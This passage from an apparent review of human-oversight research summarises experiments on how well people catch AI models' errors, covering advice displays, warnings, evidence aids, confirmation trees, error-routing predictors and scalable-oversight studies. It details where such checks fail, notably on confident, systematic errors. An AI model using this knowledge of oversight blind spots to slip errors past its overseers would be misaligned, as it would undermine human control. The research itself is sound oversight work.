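*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied reliance under covariate shift at about the same time. Liu and colleagues describe it as a study of people who know about the shift, a condition that none of their own six groups tested. The difference matters for oversight because an organisation may know that its model has never trained on young defendants but not tell the person who checks the predictions. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) then examined teaching people about machine learning, which is one of the aids for overseers.

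Liu, Lai and Tan used linear classifiers, which add up a fixed weight for each attribute or word and were simple even for 2021. The participants were members of the public, not judges. The findings are therefore a poor guide to how often people would catch a language model's mistakes in 2026, particularly when the model gives fluent reasons for a wrong answer. Newer studies could still compare people who see the predictions with people who don't, because that method depends less on the type of model.

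### Wrong advice about used cars

The experiment by Mishra and colleagues used a much newer model but did not test it on unfamiliar inputs. GPT-5.1 judged whether the asking prices of used cars listed on a German website in June 2026 were reasonable or too high. It judged each price three times, once from the photographs, once from the technical specifications, and once from both. The judgement based on both served as the advice. Three car experts supplied the ground truth.

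The 240 participants had experience buying or assessing used cars but weren't dealers or professional appraisers. Each judged 16 cars and received wrong advice on four. All saw the overall advice, and some also saw the separate judgements, the model's explanations, or both.

| What participants saw | Accepted right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
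| Overall advice only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Advice and separate judgements | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| Advice, separate judgements and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The participants with the most information scored highest in the final column, but they also overrode less of the wrong advice than any other group. They did better overall because they accepted more of the model's advice, both right and wrong, and three-quarters of the advice was right. Every group scored below the 75 per cent they would have got by always following the model. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5 per cent of their decisions, and only about a third of those overrides were justified.

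Signal detection theory uses d′ to measure how well people tell wrong advice from right, and c to measure how much evidence they need before they object. People who saw only the overall advice objected to 43.8 per cent of wrong advice and 32.2 per cent of right advice, which gives a d′ of 0.31 and a c of 0.31. For people who saw everything, d′ was 0.38 and c was 0.56. They were about as good at telling wrong advice from right, but needed more evidence before they objected. The *EduPanel* experts objected to 44 per cent of wrong scores, almost the same rate as people who saw only the overall advice, but to only 10 per cent of right scores, which gives a much higher d′ of 1.13.

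The fall from 43.8 to 35.4 per cent could be due to chance. Each figure comes from 240 decisions, because each group had 60 people who each received four pieces of wrong advice. A test across all four groups detected no difference in how people handled wrong advice (p = .218). Pooling the groups gives somewhat stronger evidence about the separate judgements. People who saw them overrode 35.8 per cent of wrong advice, compared with 41.9 per cent for those who didn't (p = .040). This analysis was exploratory, and the model got only 16 cars in the whole pool wrong.

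The effect came from cars for which the model's judgements from the photographs and the specifications agreed. People overrode 25.0 per cent of the wrong advice when they could see this agreement and 37.5 per cent when they couldn't. Yet the advice was right equally often whether the two judgements agreed or not. Mishra and colleagues point out that both judgements came from the same model and could share its assumptions and errors. Participants may have treated them as two independent opinions.

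When the two judgements conflicted, showing people the conflict made no difference to how often they overrode wrong advice. They overrode 46.7 per cent of it when they saw the conflict and 46.2 per cent when they didn't. They received no feedback, so they couldn't have learned whether a conflict was worth noticing.

In every group, participants failed to correct more than half of the wrong advice. They would probably have made some of these errors without the advice, but the study didn't measure how many, because all four groups saw it. Knowing about cars seems to have helped, since participants who knew more were more likely to override wrong advice.

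### When correcting takes effort

People may also let errors through because fixing them takes effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,784 participants who checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. It varied the quality of the first few suggestions, whether participants were paid for accuracy, and whether they had to correct the suggestions they flagged as wrong.

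Requiring people to correct the errors they flagged made them accept more wrong suggestions. Someone who notices an error can avoid redoing the work by saying nothing, and the error is then recorded as missed. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect the effort of correcting errors. Researchers can separate this effect from failure to notice errors by asking some participants only to flag them, as in this experiment.

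Participants' attitudes towards AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. Sceptical people caught more errors, and people who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. The task required only modest skill from both groups. This evidence is correlational, since researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so it doesn't show that making overseers more sceptical would help. With a model that was nearly always right, more scepticism could mostly produce false alarms.

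### Learning a repeated error or adopting it

When a model keeps making the same mistake, people have repeated chances to notice it, but they may also come to believe the wrong answer from seeing it so often. Experiments have found both results.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in another paper called *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how well people learn where an AI fails. Participants played factory workers deciding whether objects were defective. They couldn't tell by looking, so for each object they either accepted the AI's recommendation or had the right answer worked out for them. They earned a small reward for accepting a right recommendation, lost several times as much for accepting a wrong one, and neither earned nor lost money when they had the answer worked out. To earn money, they had to learn which objects the AI got wrong.

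The researchers decided in advance where the AI would fail. In some versions, a short rule described its errors, such as one combination of colour and shape, while in others the rule was longer or involved more features. They also varied whether the AI failed every time the rule applied, such as on every blue square, or only some of the time. Participants did better when the rule was short and when it held every time.

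By that standard, the extra-leg error should be easy to learn, since one short rule covers it and the models Vo and colleagues tested made it nearly every time. But the factory workers saw each object's colour and shape directly, and learned the result after every decision. An overseer has to count the legs before applying the rule, and by then already knows the right answer. Learning the pattern still helps if it prompts the overseer to count.

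People have more trouble learning that a model fails on a group of inputs when it fails on them less often. If a model misjudges every blue square, a worker will see three errors in the first three. If it misjudges only 30 per cent of them, there is about a 34 per cent chance (0.7³) that the first three will all be right, and the worker may conclude that the model handles blue squares well.

In three experiments in *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants sorted images of tissue samples for a made-up medical diagnosis. Some had help from an AI that made a systematic mistake on one kind of sample, and its recommendations led many of them to make the same mistake. People who had used the AI kept making its errors after it was taken away, rather than learning to correct them.

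Because of this, a measurement of unaided accuracy may not apply to people who have used the model for a long time. Researchers usually test people who have never used the model, or test them before they see its answers. After a year of using the model, an organisation's staff may no longer do as well without it. Their unaided correction share would then be lower than that of newcomers, and the difference would be greatest on the errors that the model repeats. The organisation might also wrongly conclude that its staff agree with the model because the model is right.

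Feedback may explain why people learned to recognize the AI's error in one experiment and adopted it in the other. The factory workers found out each time whether the AI had been right, and lost money if they had trusted it wrongly. Someone who accepts a diagnosis and never hears what happened to the patient has no such reason to change their mind. The tasks also differ in other ways, so only an experiment that varied feedback on the same repeated error could show whether feedback made the difference.

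Participants had just learned the laboratory task that used the tissue samples. A pathologist with 20 years of practice would probably be slower than they were to adopt an AI's error, but a trainee who learned the work alongside the AI would be more like the participants.

### Unfamiliar inputs and systematic errors, together

None of these experiments establishes that a trained model was systematically wrong on inputs unfamiliar to it. Liu, Lai and Tan come closest. They know the inputs were new to the model because they left them out of its training data. But they divide the results by whether a prediction was right, not by the direction of the error. A model trained on older defendants might consistently underestimate the risk that young ones pose, or it might err in both directions. People who suspected consistent underestimation could correct it by raising the model's estimates, but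 no adjustment that simple would correct errors in both directions.

The experiments with factory objects and tissue samples have the opposite limitation. The researchers designed the errors to be systematic, but the errors didn't come from a model processing inputs unlike its training data. These studies therefore show how people respond to a repeated error, whatever its cause.

The wrong advice in the used-car experiment came from a real model, but the researchers balanced it so that half called an overpriced car reasonable and half called a reasonable price too high. This sensibly prevented participants from doing well by always giving the same answer, but it also removed any overall bias in the advice that they might have learned to correct.

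The last three sets of findings are therefore indirect evidence about systematic errors on unfamiliar inputs. Combining them with the results on young defendants requires assuming that people respond to a repeated error the same way whether it comes from a designed rule or from a gap in the training data. This is plausible when the person sees only the output, but less so when the input looks strange, because a picture of a five-legged dog may make people more wary than an ordinary blue square does.

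The leg-counting pictures would allow a direct test of whether people can correct a model's errors, because many models get them wrong in the same way and people with enough time mostly count correctly. Researchers would still have to compare people who see the model's answers with people who count alone.

### Why people misjudge where a model will fail

An overseer with limited time has to guess which outputs to check closely. The developer's published accuracy can guide that guess, but *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) warns that this figure becomes unreliable on out-of-distribution data, because the model performs differently there.

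The error can be large even for a skilled overseer. In the invented leg-counting test from the previous section, the model was right on 98 per cent of familiar pictures and 10 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Take an overseer with a d′ of 2, who treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If this person believes that 2 per cent of answers are wrong, the best criterion is

c* = (1 / 2) × ln(0.98 / 0.02) ≈ 1.95

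and the hit rate is only about 17 per cent. On the unfamiliar pictures, where 90 per cent of answers are wrong, the best criterion would be about −1.10, with a hit rate of about 98 per cent. The overseer's eyesight and attention are the same in both cases. Five errors in six get through because of a mistaken belief about how often the model is wrong.

People also form such beliefs from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this process the human generalization function. They showed people whether a language model had answered one question correctly and asked how likely it was to answer another correctly, collecting about 19,000 judgements across 79 tasks. The judgements followed regular patterns, which other language models could learn to predict.

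A person who makes a mistake in simple arithmetic will probably struggle with calculus. People reason the same way about language models, but this reasoning predicts the models' failures less well. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions that people chose to give them.

An invented example shows why. A weak model fails so visibly that people trust it with only 20 questions out of 100, and it gets 19 right. People are more impressed by a stronger model, so they trust it with 90, and it gets 76 right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 10, the weak model scores 19 − 10 = 9 and the stronger one 76 − 140 = −64. The stronger model scores lower because people can't tell which 14 questions it will get wrong. The language models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may fail on different questions,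 but people would still have to learn which ones.

This reasoning would also work badly with altered animals. Someone who has seen a model correctly name a dog's breed and describe its collar will probably expect it to count the dog's legs correctly too, because counting legs is the easiest of these tasks for a person.

When people do question an answer, they often judge it by whether its reasons sound right. Liu and colleagues asked 15 students to think aloud while they judged cases with the model's help. One student objected when the model treated a drug offence as a sign that a defendant would break the terms of release, because drug offences seemed minor to the student. Another was puzzled that the model treated violent offences as a sign that a defendant would comply. The researchers suggest that defendants facing serious charges may be more careful because they have more to lose, but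 participants struggled to think of this explanation themselves.

This habit helps people catch a model that relies on an absurd pattern, but it also leads them to reject useful patterns they can't explain. It does little to help them catch a wrong answer that sounds familiar, because almost everyone would accept "dogs have four legs" as a reason.

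## Aids that help people catch and fix errors

People who judge an answer by whether its reasons sound right will accept plausible mistakes, so researchers have tried to give overseers a better basis for judging answers. Some aids add information about the model or the case. Others change the procedure, for example by having the person answer without seeing the model's output.

An aid can make people reject more of a model's wrong answers by improving their discrimination, meaning how well they tell wrong answers from right ones, or just by making them reject more answers of every kind. Suppose a model is right on 95 of 100 cases, and a warning raises the rejection rate by 20 percentage points for both right and wrong answers. People then reject one more wrong answer and 19 more right ones.

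### Descriptions of known failures

An organisation that knows where its model fails can describe those failures to its overseers, for instance by telling them that the model is unreliable on photographs taken in snow. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested such descriptions in tasks involving fake reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. They found that the descriptions could raise accuracy by helping people identify more of the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was accurate.

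A description can help even people who can't judge individual answers. Suppose a model gets 18 of 900 familiar pictures wrong and 90 of 100 unfamiliar ones. If an overseer rejects every answer about an unfamiliar picture and accepts the rest, they reject 90 of the 108 wrong answers and only 10 of the 892 right ones. The overseer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones very well over the whole set, even though they can't tell which answers are wrong within either group.

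Describing a group of inputs on which the model fails works only if people can recognise the group without solving the task. An overseer can see snow at a glance and read a defendant's age in the record. But recognising a five-legged dog requires counting its legs, which is the task itself, so the description serves only as a reminder to count. A description also helps less when the model fails on only part of the group. Liu, Lai and Tan's pretrial model was wrong on about 45 per cent of young defendants, so an overseer who reversed all its predictions for them would have lowered accuracy on that group from about 55 to 45 per cent.

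### Practice at finding faults

If nobody has described a model's failures, people might learn to spot them by practising on examples. He et al. tested this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. A classifier gave its answer and highlighted the ten words that most influenced it. Participants judged ten reviews, worked through eight practice cases, and then judged ten more. In the practice cases, they corrected the highlights, said whether the classifier was right, and received feedback on both. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

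After the practice, people's average accuracy fell from 67 to 63 per cent. When the classifier disagreed with their first answers, they switched to its answer 28 per cent of the time, down from 34. They took its correct advice less often (30 per cent, down from 38) and kept their own correct answers no more often (61 per cent, down from 64). The practice evidently had not made them better at telling the classifier's correct advice from its wrong advice. They followed it less overall, even though it was right on eight reviews in ten.

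The choice of practice cases may have contributed to the decline. The classifier was wrong on half of them, compared with a fifth of the test reviews, so people who took the practice as typical would have underrated the classifier. However, He and colleagues found no significant differences when they compared the changes in all four groups, including the control group, so the practice may not have caused the whole decline.

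The practice errors also had no common cause for people to discover. The researchers chose cases to balance right advice with wrong advice and helpful highlights with unhelpful ones, so people learned that the classifier could be wrong but not which kinds of cases it got wrong. Practice on a systematic error, such as one that recurs on animals with extra legs, might work better because each example would prepare people for the next.

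### Warnings about AI error and bias

A warning is the easiest aid to add, since it can be a single sentence on the screen. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments with 616 people in total. As in their earlier experiments, participants classified images of tissue for a made-up diagnosis. An AI that made one kind of systematic error helped most of them with the first 60 images, and everyone then classified 25 more without help.

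In the first experiment, some participants learned that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, some learned that it was right 80 per cent of the time, and the rest learned nothing about its accuracy. Stating the error rate did more than stating the equivalent accuracy rate to stop people from following wrong suggestions and adopting the bias. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be mistaken and biased also reduced how much of the bias people adopted.

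The third experiment added a group that never had the AI's help. People who received both the warning and the AI's help still made more errors than this group. The warning reduced the harm from the AI's advice but did not remove it.

Following fewer wrong suggestions doesn't by itself show that people have become better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones, because people who are warier of every suggestion will also follow fewer wrong ones. Vicente and Matute describe earlier experiments by Kim and Song that suggest general wariness. Stating an AI's performance made people less likely to accept its recommendations, whether it was given as 80 per cent accuracy or a 20 per cent error rate. People couldn't learn from any of these messages which suggestions to distrust, so they could only have become better at spotting wrong ones by examining the samples more carefully.

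### Matching parts of an image to examples

Other aids show people why the model gave its answer, in a form they can check. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) built image classifiers that first find the 50 training images most similar overall to the new image. The classifiers then re-rank these images by how closely their best-matching small patches resemble patches of the new image, and predict the most common class among the top 20.

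The explanation shows up to five of these training images with the matching patches marked. In one example, a simpler classifier that compared only whole images labeled an ibex as a parachute because the photograph had clouds and blue sky, as many parachute pictures do. A person who sees five parachutes next to the ibex can tell that the sky is all they have in common. The patch-based classifier matched parts of the animal and labeled it correctly.

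In the human study, about 350 people per data set saw an image, the classifier's label and confidence, and usually an explanation, then said whether the label was right. One data set contained images of everyday objects, and the other contained images of 200 bird species. Nguyen and colleagues report that matched patches helped people reject wrong labels more accurately than any other explanation they tested. They also showed some people the same example images without the patches marked, to separate the effect of the patches from that of the examples.

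The result has limitations. Half of the labels that people checked were wrong, far more than an overseer of a good model would usually see. People judged only ordinary test photographs. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the classifiers alone on sketches, artworks and images altered to fool them, where the patch-based ones were one to five percentage points more accurate than a standard network. The explanation may also leave out what is unusual about an image, because it marks only the best matches. For a five-legged dog, it could match the head, tail and back to those of ordinary dogs and make the picture look more ordinary than it is.

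### Evidence without a verdict

Another aid shows people the material behind a model's answer but not the answer itself. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of this aid for fact-checking. People judged whether single sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. A second AI system searched the web for each claim, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The second system's verdicts are the model outputs that people could correct.

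The comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure, and its verdicts were right for only 60.5 per cent of them. About 72 people took part in each version of the experiment. The table shows how people's accuracy with each display differed from the accuracy of people who worked without the assistant.

| What people saw | Where the assistant was right | Where the assistant was wrong |
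|---|---|---|
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected evidence | Rose from 71.3% to 79.3% | No significant change (61.5% and 64.0%) |
| Evidence and reasoning | Rose | No significant change |
| Verdict alone | Rose | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Rose | Fell |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Rose to 86% | Fell |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Rose to 84% | Fell |
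| Two opposing arguments with opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

The fullest displays mainly moved people towards the assistant's verdict, so they helped the most when it was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. This happened despite warnings in several places on the display that its contents could mislead.

Showing selected evidence was the only aid that significantly raised accuracy over all 280 sentences, to 73.3 per cent. d′, with the assistant's wrong verdicts as the signal, rose from about 0.85 to 1.18, so people's answers better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. The people shown this evidence never saw the assistant's verdicts, so they became better at checking the sentences rather than at judging the assistant. That improvement is more useful to an overseer because it doesn't depend on knowing how the assistant fails.

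Jain and colleagues suggest that the assistant's evidence may be sound even when its verdict is wrong. For example, the assistant might find the right passage but misread it, and a person who reads the passage could catch the error. But if the assistant always searches for the old wording of a law, it will find quotations that support its mistake, and a person who reads only those quotations will probably agree with it.

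The benefit didn't last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Evidence no longer helped the raters significantly, and the display that showed everything made them less accurate than they were without help. An organisation that tests an aid on newcomers should repeat the test once those people have experience.

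### Answering separately

Hiding the model's verdict keeps it from influencing people, but a correct verdict is useful information. Berger and colleagues use the verdict without showing it to anyone. In their procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and a model answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who also answers without seeing the model's output, decides between the two answers.

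They simulated the procedure with answers that 1,229 people had given in earlier experiments. The ten data sets covered skin cancer, bowel examinations, deepfakes, news headlines, fake reviews and rearrest, among other topics. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in every data set, by 4.45 percentage points overall. In 16 further comparisons, where the people receiving advice also saw an explanation, the tree did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from judging whether hotel reviews were fake. People alone were right only 51 per cent of the time on that task, so the second person's answer was little better than chance.

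Despite its overall gain, the tree was less accurate than advice where the model was wrong, by 11.89 points, which matters for oversight. Where the model was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate. If both gaps stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage once the model's accuracy fell below about 53 per cent, which can easily happen on unfamiliar inputs.

The tree has an advantage over advice mostly because its second person sides with the model more often, and the model was right 77 per cent of the time in these data sets. People who received advice that contradicted their first answer adopted it 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The second person in the tree sided with the model in 71 per cent of disagreements when it was right and 53 per cent when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43 for advice and 0.48 for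 the tree, so people told right model answers from wrong ones almost equally well under both procedures.

If errors are independent and people have accuracy p₁ and the model p₂, the tree's accuracy is

p₁p₂ + p₁²(1 − p₂) + p₁(1 − p₁)p₂

When a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the model, the model's error is corrected only if both people are right. If each is right 70 per cent of the time when the model is wrong, they would correct 49 per cent of its errors. One such person working alone with advice, who keeps a right answer 80 per cent of the time when the advice is wrong, would correct 56 per cent.

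The squared term matters less for errors that people find easy. Vo and colleagues found that people who had two seconds to look were right on about 94 per cent of the altered animals. Two of them would correct about 88 per cent of a model's errors on such pictures if their own errors were unrelated. If they had only 0.2 seconds and were right half the time, they would correct 25 per cent.

The tree also takes more human work than advice does. A person has to answer every case in full, and 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the data set, needed a second person. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior staff only in that second role, so that they see only the disputed cases. But nobody who answers sees the model's mistakes, so staff are less likely to adopt them over time.

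### Sending the likely errors to people

An organisation that can't afford to have a person check every case can try to send people only the cases the model probably got wrong. The simplest way is to use the model's confidence. Jain and colleagues ran their assistant 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. They accepted the verdict when this share was above 62 per cent and gave the other sentences to people.

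The assistant alone was right on 87.7 per cent of the 1,918 sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent when people took over the 280 uncertain ones and voted on the answer, and to 91.3 per cent when they also saw the evidence, an example of complementary performance.

By the same figures, the assistant made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125 or so never reached a person because the assistant was confident about them. With the best version of the procedure, these made up about three-quarters of the remaining errors.

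A separate model might predict errors that the first model's confidence doesn't reveal. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, call the predictor a mentor and the model whose errors it predicts a mentee. The mentor receives the same image as the mentee and learns from examples labeled by whether the mentee was right. It also learns to match the mentee's probabilities for each class, which improves its predictions. Han and Zhang trained their best mentor on adversarial images, which have tiny pixel changes designed to make the mentee err.

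The mentor's score was the average of its accuracy on the mentee's right answers and its accuracy on the wrong ones, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The mentor averaged 70.4 per cent across undistorted, distorted and adversarial images. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.7 averaged 65.1 per cent, but it did better than the mentor on undistorted images (77.5 against 73.3 per cent) and on all four ordinary distortions. The mentor's higher average came from adversarial images, on which the mentee was often confidently wrong.

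Han and Zhang also tried the mentor on kinds of image absent from its training. It scored 70 to 71 per cent on objects with replaced backgrounds and about 62 to 63 per cent on artworks and sketches. These scores are above chance, but the mentor would still miss many errors. Nguyen and colleagues tested a network of the mentee's type and accuracy, and it got only 24 per cent of the sketches right. It would get about 760 of every 1,000 sketches wrong. If the mentor recognised right and wrong answers equally well, it would flag about 475 of those errors and miss the other 285. Someone who noticed that the images were sketches could instead send all of them to people.

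*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) focuses on the most harmful errors, such as mistaking a malignant skin lesion for a benign one. One small model uses the probabilities that the classifier gives each class to predict whether the classifier's answer is wrong. If so, a second small model predicts whether the error is harmful. If it predicts a harmful error, the system changes the diagnosis to the most probable one in the other category, without human review. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates propose sending ambiguous cases to a person in future work.

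On 1,512 images of skin lesions, confusions between benign and malignant fell from 220 to 145. All of the improvement came from false alarms about cancer, which fell from 153 to 75, while missed cancers rose slightly from 67 to 70. On prostate tissue, missed cancers fell from 136 to 115. The skin result shows why a predictor of harmful errors needs separate scores for missed cancers and false alarms. A clinic that used the predictor to choose cases for a dermatologist might spare many patients unnecessary worry without finding more cancers.

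### A confident error that nobody has seen before

Routing works worst on systematic errors that the model makes confidently and that are new to the predictor. For example, a model might start to receive pictures of animals with extra legs and answer that each mammal has four legs, as confidently as it does for ordinary mammals.

People would rarely catch the problem by checking whether runs agree. The models that Vo and colleagues ran five times gave their most common answer on about 93 per cent of runs on average, well above the 62 per cent threshold in the fact-checking study.

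If a model gives the same probabilities for a four-legged dog and a five-legged one, a predictor that receives only those probabilities must make the same prediction for both. This limit applies to the kind of detector that Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates use, however much training data it has.

A mentor has a better chance because it takes the picture as input. But it has to treat the extra leg as a sign that the model may be wrong, without having been trained on any such failures. The classifier that Vo and colleagues trained to spot extra legs learned from thousands of examples. Han and Zhang's results on unseen kinds of image are encouraging, but they come from tests on sketches, artworks and changed backgrounds, which alter much of the picture. An extra leg alters a small part and leaves the animal easy to recognise, so a mentor may well predict that the model is right.

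Random checks don't depend on any such prediction. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures show an extra leg. If a person answers questions about 200 randomly chosen pictures without seeing the model's output, there is about an 87 per cent chance that at least one will show an extra leg. A single disagreement between the person and the model over a dog's legs gives the organisation a reason to test more animals, though it doesn't establish a systematic error.

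### What each aid requires

The aids differ in how much an organisation must know before it can use them. Here, "labels" means correct answers for a set of cases, which the organisation needs to find out where its model was wrong.

| Aid | Must someone know the failure in advance? | Does it need labels? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of failures | Yes | Yes, to find the failing group | People can recognise the group |
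| Practice at finding faults | No, but it teaches only the errors in the examples | Yes, for feedback | Examples with a pattern to learn |
| Warning | No | Only if it states an error rate | People can judge the cases themselves |
| Matched image parts | No | Only those in the training data | A classifier that works by comparison |
| Evidence without a verdict | No | No | Evidence that isn't wrong in the same way as the model |
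| Separate answers | No | No | People who are usually right alone, and time for every case |
| Routing by confidence | No | Yes, to choose a threshold | Confidence that falls when the model is wrong |
| Routing by an error predictor | Similar errors should appear in its training | Yes, to train it | Signs of the error in what the predictor sees |

When nobody has discovered an error yet, an organisation has to start with aids that need neither labels nor knowledge of the failure. Among these, a warning doesn't show people where to look, and evidence helps only if the model's mistake hasn't influenced the search for it. Having people answer separately from the model is more dependable when they can do the task, but it takes the most work.

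The organisation can reduce that work once it understands the error. If people who answer separately keep writing "five" where the model writes "four", someone can check the pictures and confirm the pattern. The organisation can then use the confirmed cases as labels to train a predictor, and as examples for describing the error or for practice. After that, it could stop checking every animal picture and rely on the predictor to flag extra legs, but it would still need some separate answers to discover the next error.

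## What the measurements imply for human oversight

Having people answer separately from a model works only when they can do the task themselves, and much of what language models produce is too long or too specialised for that. A person can count an animal's legs in two seconds, but checking a model's legal argument may take someone with a law degree a day, and two lawyers may still disagree about it. The results on images are therefore a poor guide to how many of a language model's errors people would correct.

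The experimental design applies better to studies of oversight. Researchers can still compare people alone, the model alone and both together, and score the cases the model got wrong separately. To get correct answers for scoring, they can choose questions that specialists can answer but the participants can't. This is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the participants and that of the specialists. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a simplified version of this design to study scalable oversight, which means supervising models on tasks that the overseers can't reliably judge on their own.

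### Chatting with an unreliable model

Participants chatted freely with an AI assistant made by Anthropic and then chose one of four answers. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Others came from QuALITY and were about a story of about 5,000 words, which participants could consult for only five minutes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
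|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, with the best prompting method tested | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

This is complementary performance, with a gain of about ten points over the model's best result alone. But each human figure comes from only four people. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each task, who did much better without help than the model did. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which an overseer at work would rarely see. Participants were often too confident as well. On exam questions where their combined vote gave an answer 99 per cent confidence, that answer was right 81 per cent of the time.

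*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the conversations and suggests that some of the gain on the exam questions may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. Conversations that led to a right answer had 4.5 human turns on average, compared with 5.6 for those that led to a wrong one, and accuracy was highest when people didn't consult the model at all. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so these figures don't prove that questioning the model was useless.

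A rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose people know the answer to a share k of the questions and guess among four options on the rest. Their unaided accuracy of 57.2 per cent then implies

k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.572, so k ≈ 0.43

If they give the model's answer whenever they would otherwise guess, and the model is right on 57.2 per cent of those questions too, the pair reaches

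0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 75.6%

The measured figure was 75.4 per cent. The close match is partly luck, since people don't always know which questions they can answer, and the model may do worse on questions that people can't answer. Still, people could have beaten the model by this much without judging its arguments.

The strategy corrects an error only when the person already knows the answer. In 2022 the model still got many of the questions that people could answer wrong. Once a model correctly answers every question the person can, the strategy corrects nothing, and the person and model together are exactly as accurate as the model alone.

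Recchia and colleagues point out that this explanation doesn't fit the story questions, because nobody had time to read the whole story. Participants answering these questions often asked the model for a quotation and looked it up in the text. The quotation gave them something they could check for themselves, as the evidence did for the fact-checkers who saw it without a verdict.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

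Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own, with two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They chose questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with a language model. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, and people who chatted with it were right 69 per cent. Another group first read the model's arguments for both answers and scored 73 per cent, which was not significantly different from the model's score. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an earlier and longer version of the paper, reports that reading both arguments improved accuracy where the model was wrong. Jain and colleagues found no such benefit from opposing arguments in their fact-checking study, so the evidence for this aid is mixed.

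People had much more time in the main experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK each judged 48 questions. They estimated how likely each option was, saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Of the 48 answers, 36 were right. Half of the participants also received research questions that the model had written to help them check each answer.

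The research questions didn't help. People who had them were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for people who didn't. Someone who accepted every answer would have been right 75 per cent of the time and saved about 16 hours of research.

After their research, people were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they learned something about which answers to trust. Several participants said they trusted the model more because they had found nothing to contradict it.

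That reasoning is partly right. Suppose an answer has a 75 per cent chance of being right, and research exposes 40 per cent of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If a person finds no contradiction, the chance that the answer is right rises to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6), or about 83 per cent. But confidence in the wrong answers that research exposed would drop to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers would fall from 75 to 50 per cent, whereas in the experiment it rose. Either people gave too much weight to evidence that supported the model's answer, as Recchia and colleagues believe, or the material they found on these 12 questions was misleading.

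Recchia and colleagues stress that their null results apply to the simple methods and settings they tested, and are weak evidence about whether scalable oversight can work in general. They didn't test debates with several turns, and specialists might have caught errors that lay people missed. The guidance was also mediocre. Experts thought only 39 per cent of the research questions for the model's wrong answers would point a non-expert towards the right answer. The researchers planned the experiment to detect a gain of about four questions in 48, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

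### Help with the answers a model is least sure of

The models in those experiments are old. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and questions on subjects from graduate-level science to deception by AI assistants. One form of help showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. The researchers tested this help on questions where the model had low confidence, and the table gives people's accuracy on 122 of them.

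| Items | Without the help | With the help | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 that the model got right | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 |
| 76 that the model got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 |

The 5.3-point gain is not statistically significant (95 per cent interval: −2.2 to 12.7). Xu and colleagues conclude that people benefited mainly by adopting correct suggestions rather than overriding wrong ones. That is probably true, but the two gains differ by 12 points with a margin of error of roughly 14, so this difference could also be due to chance.

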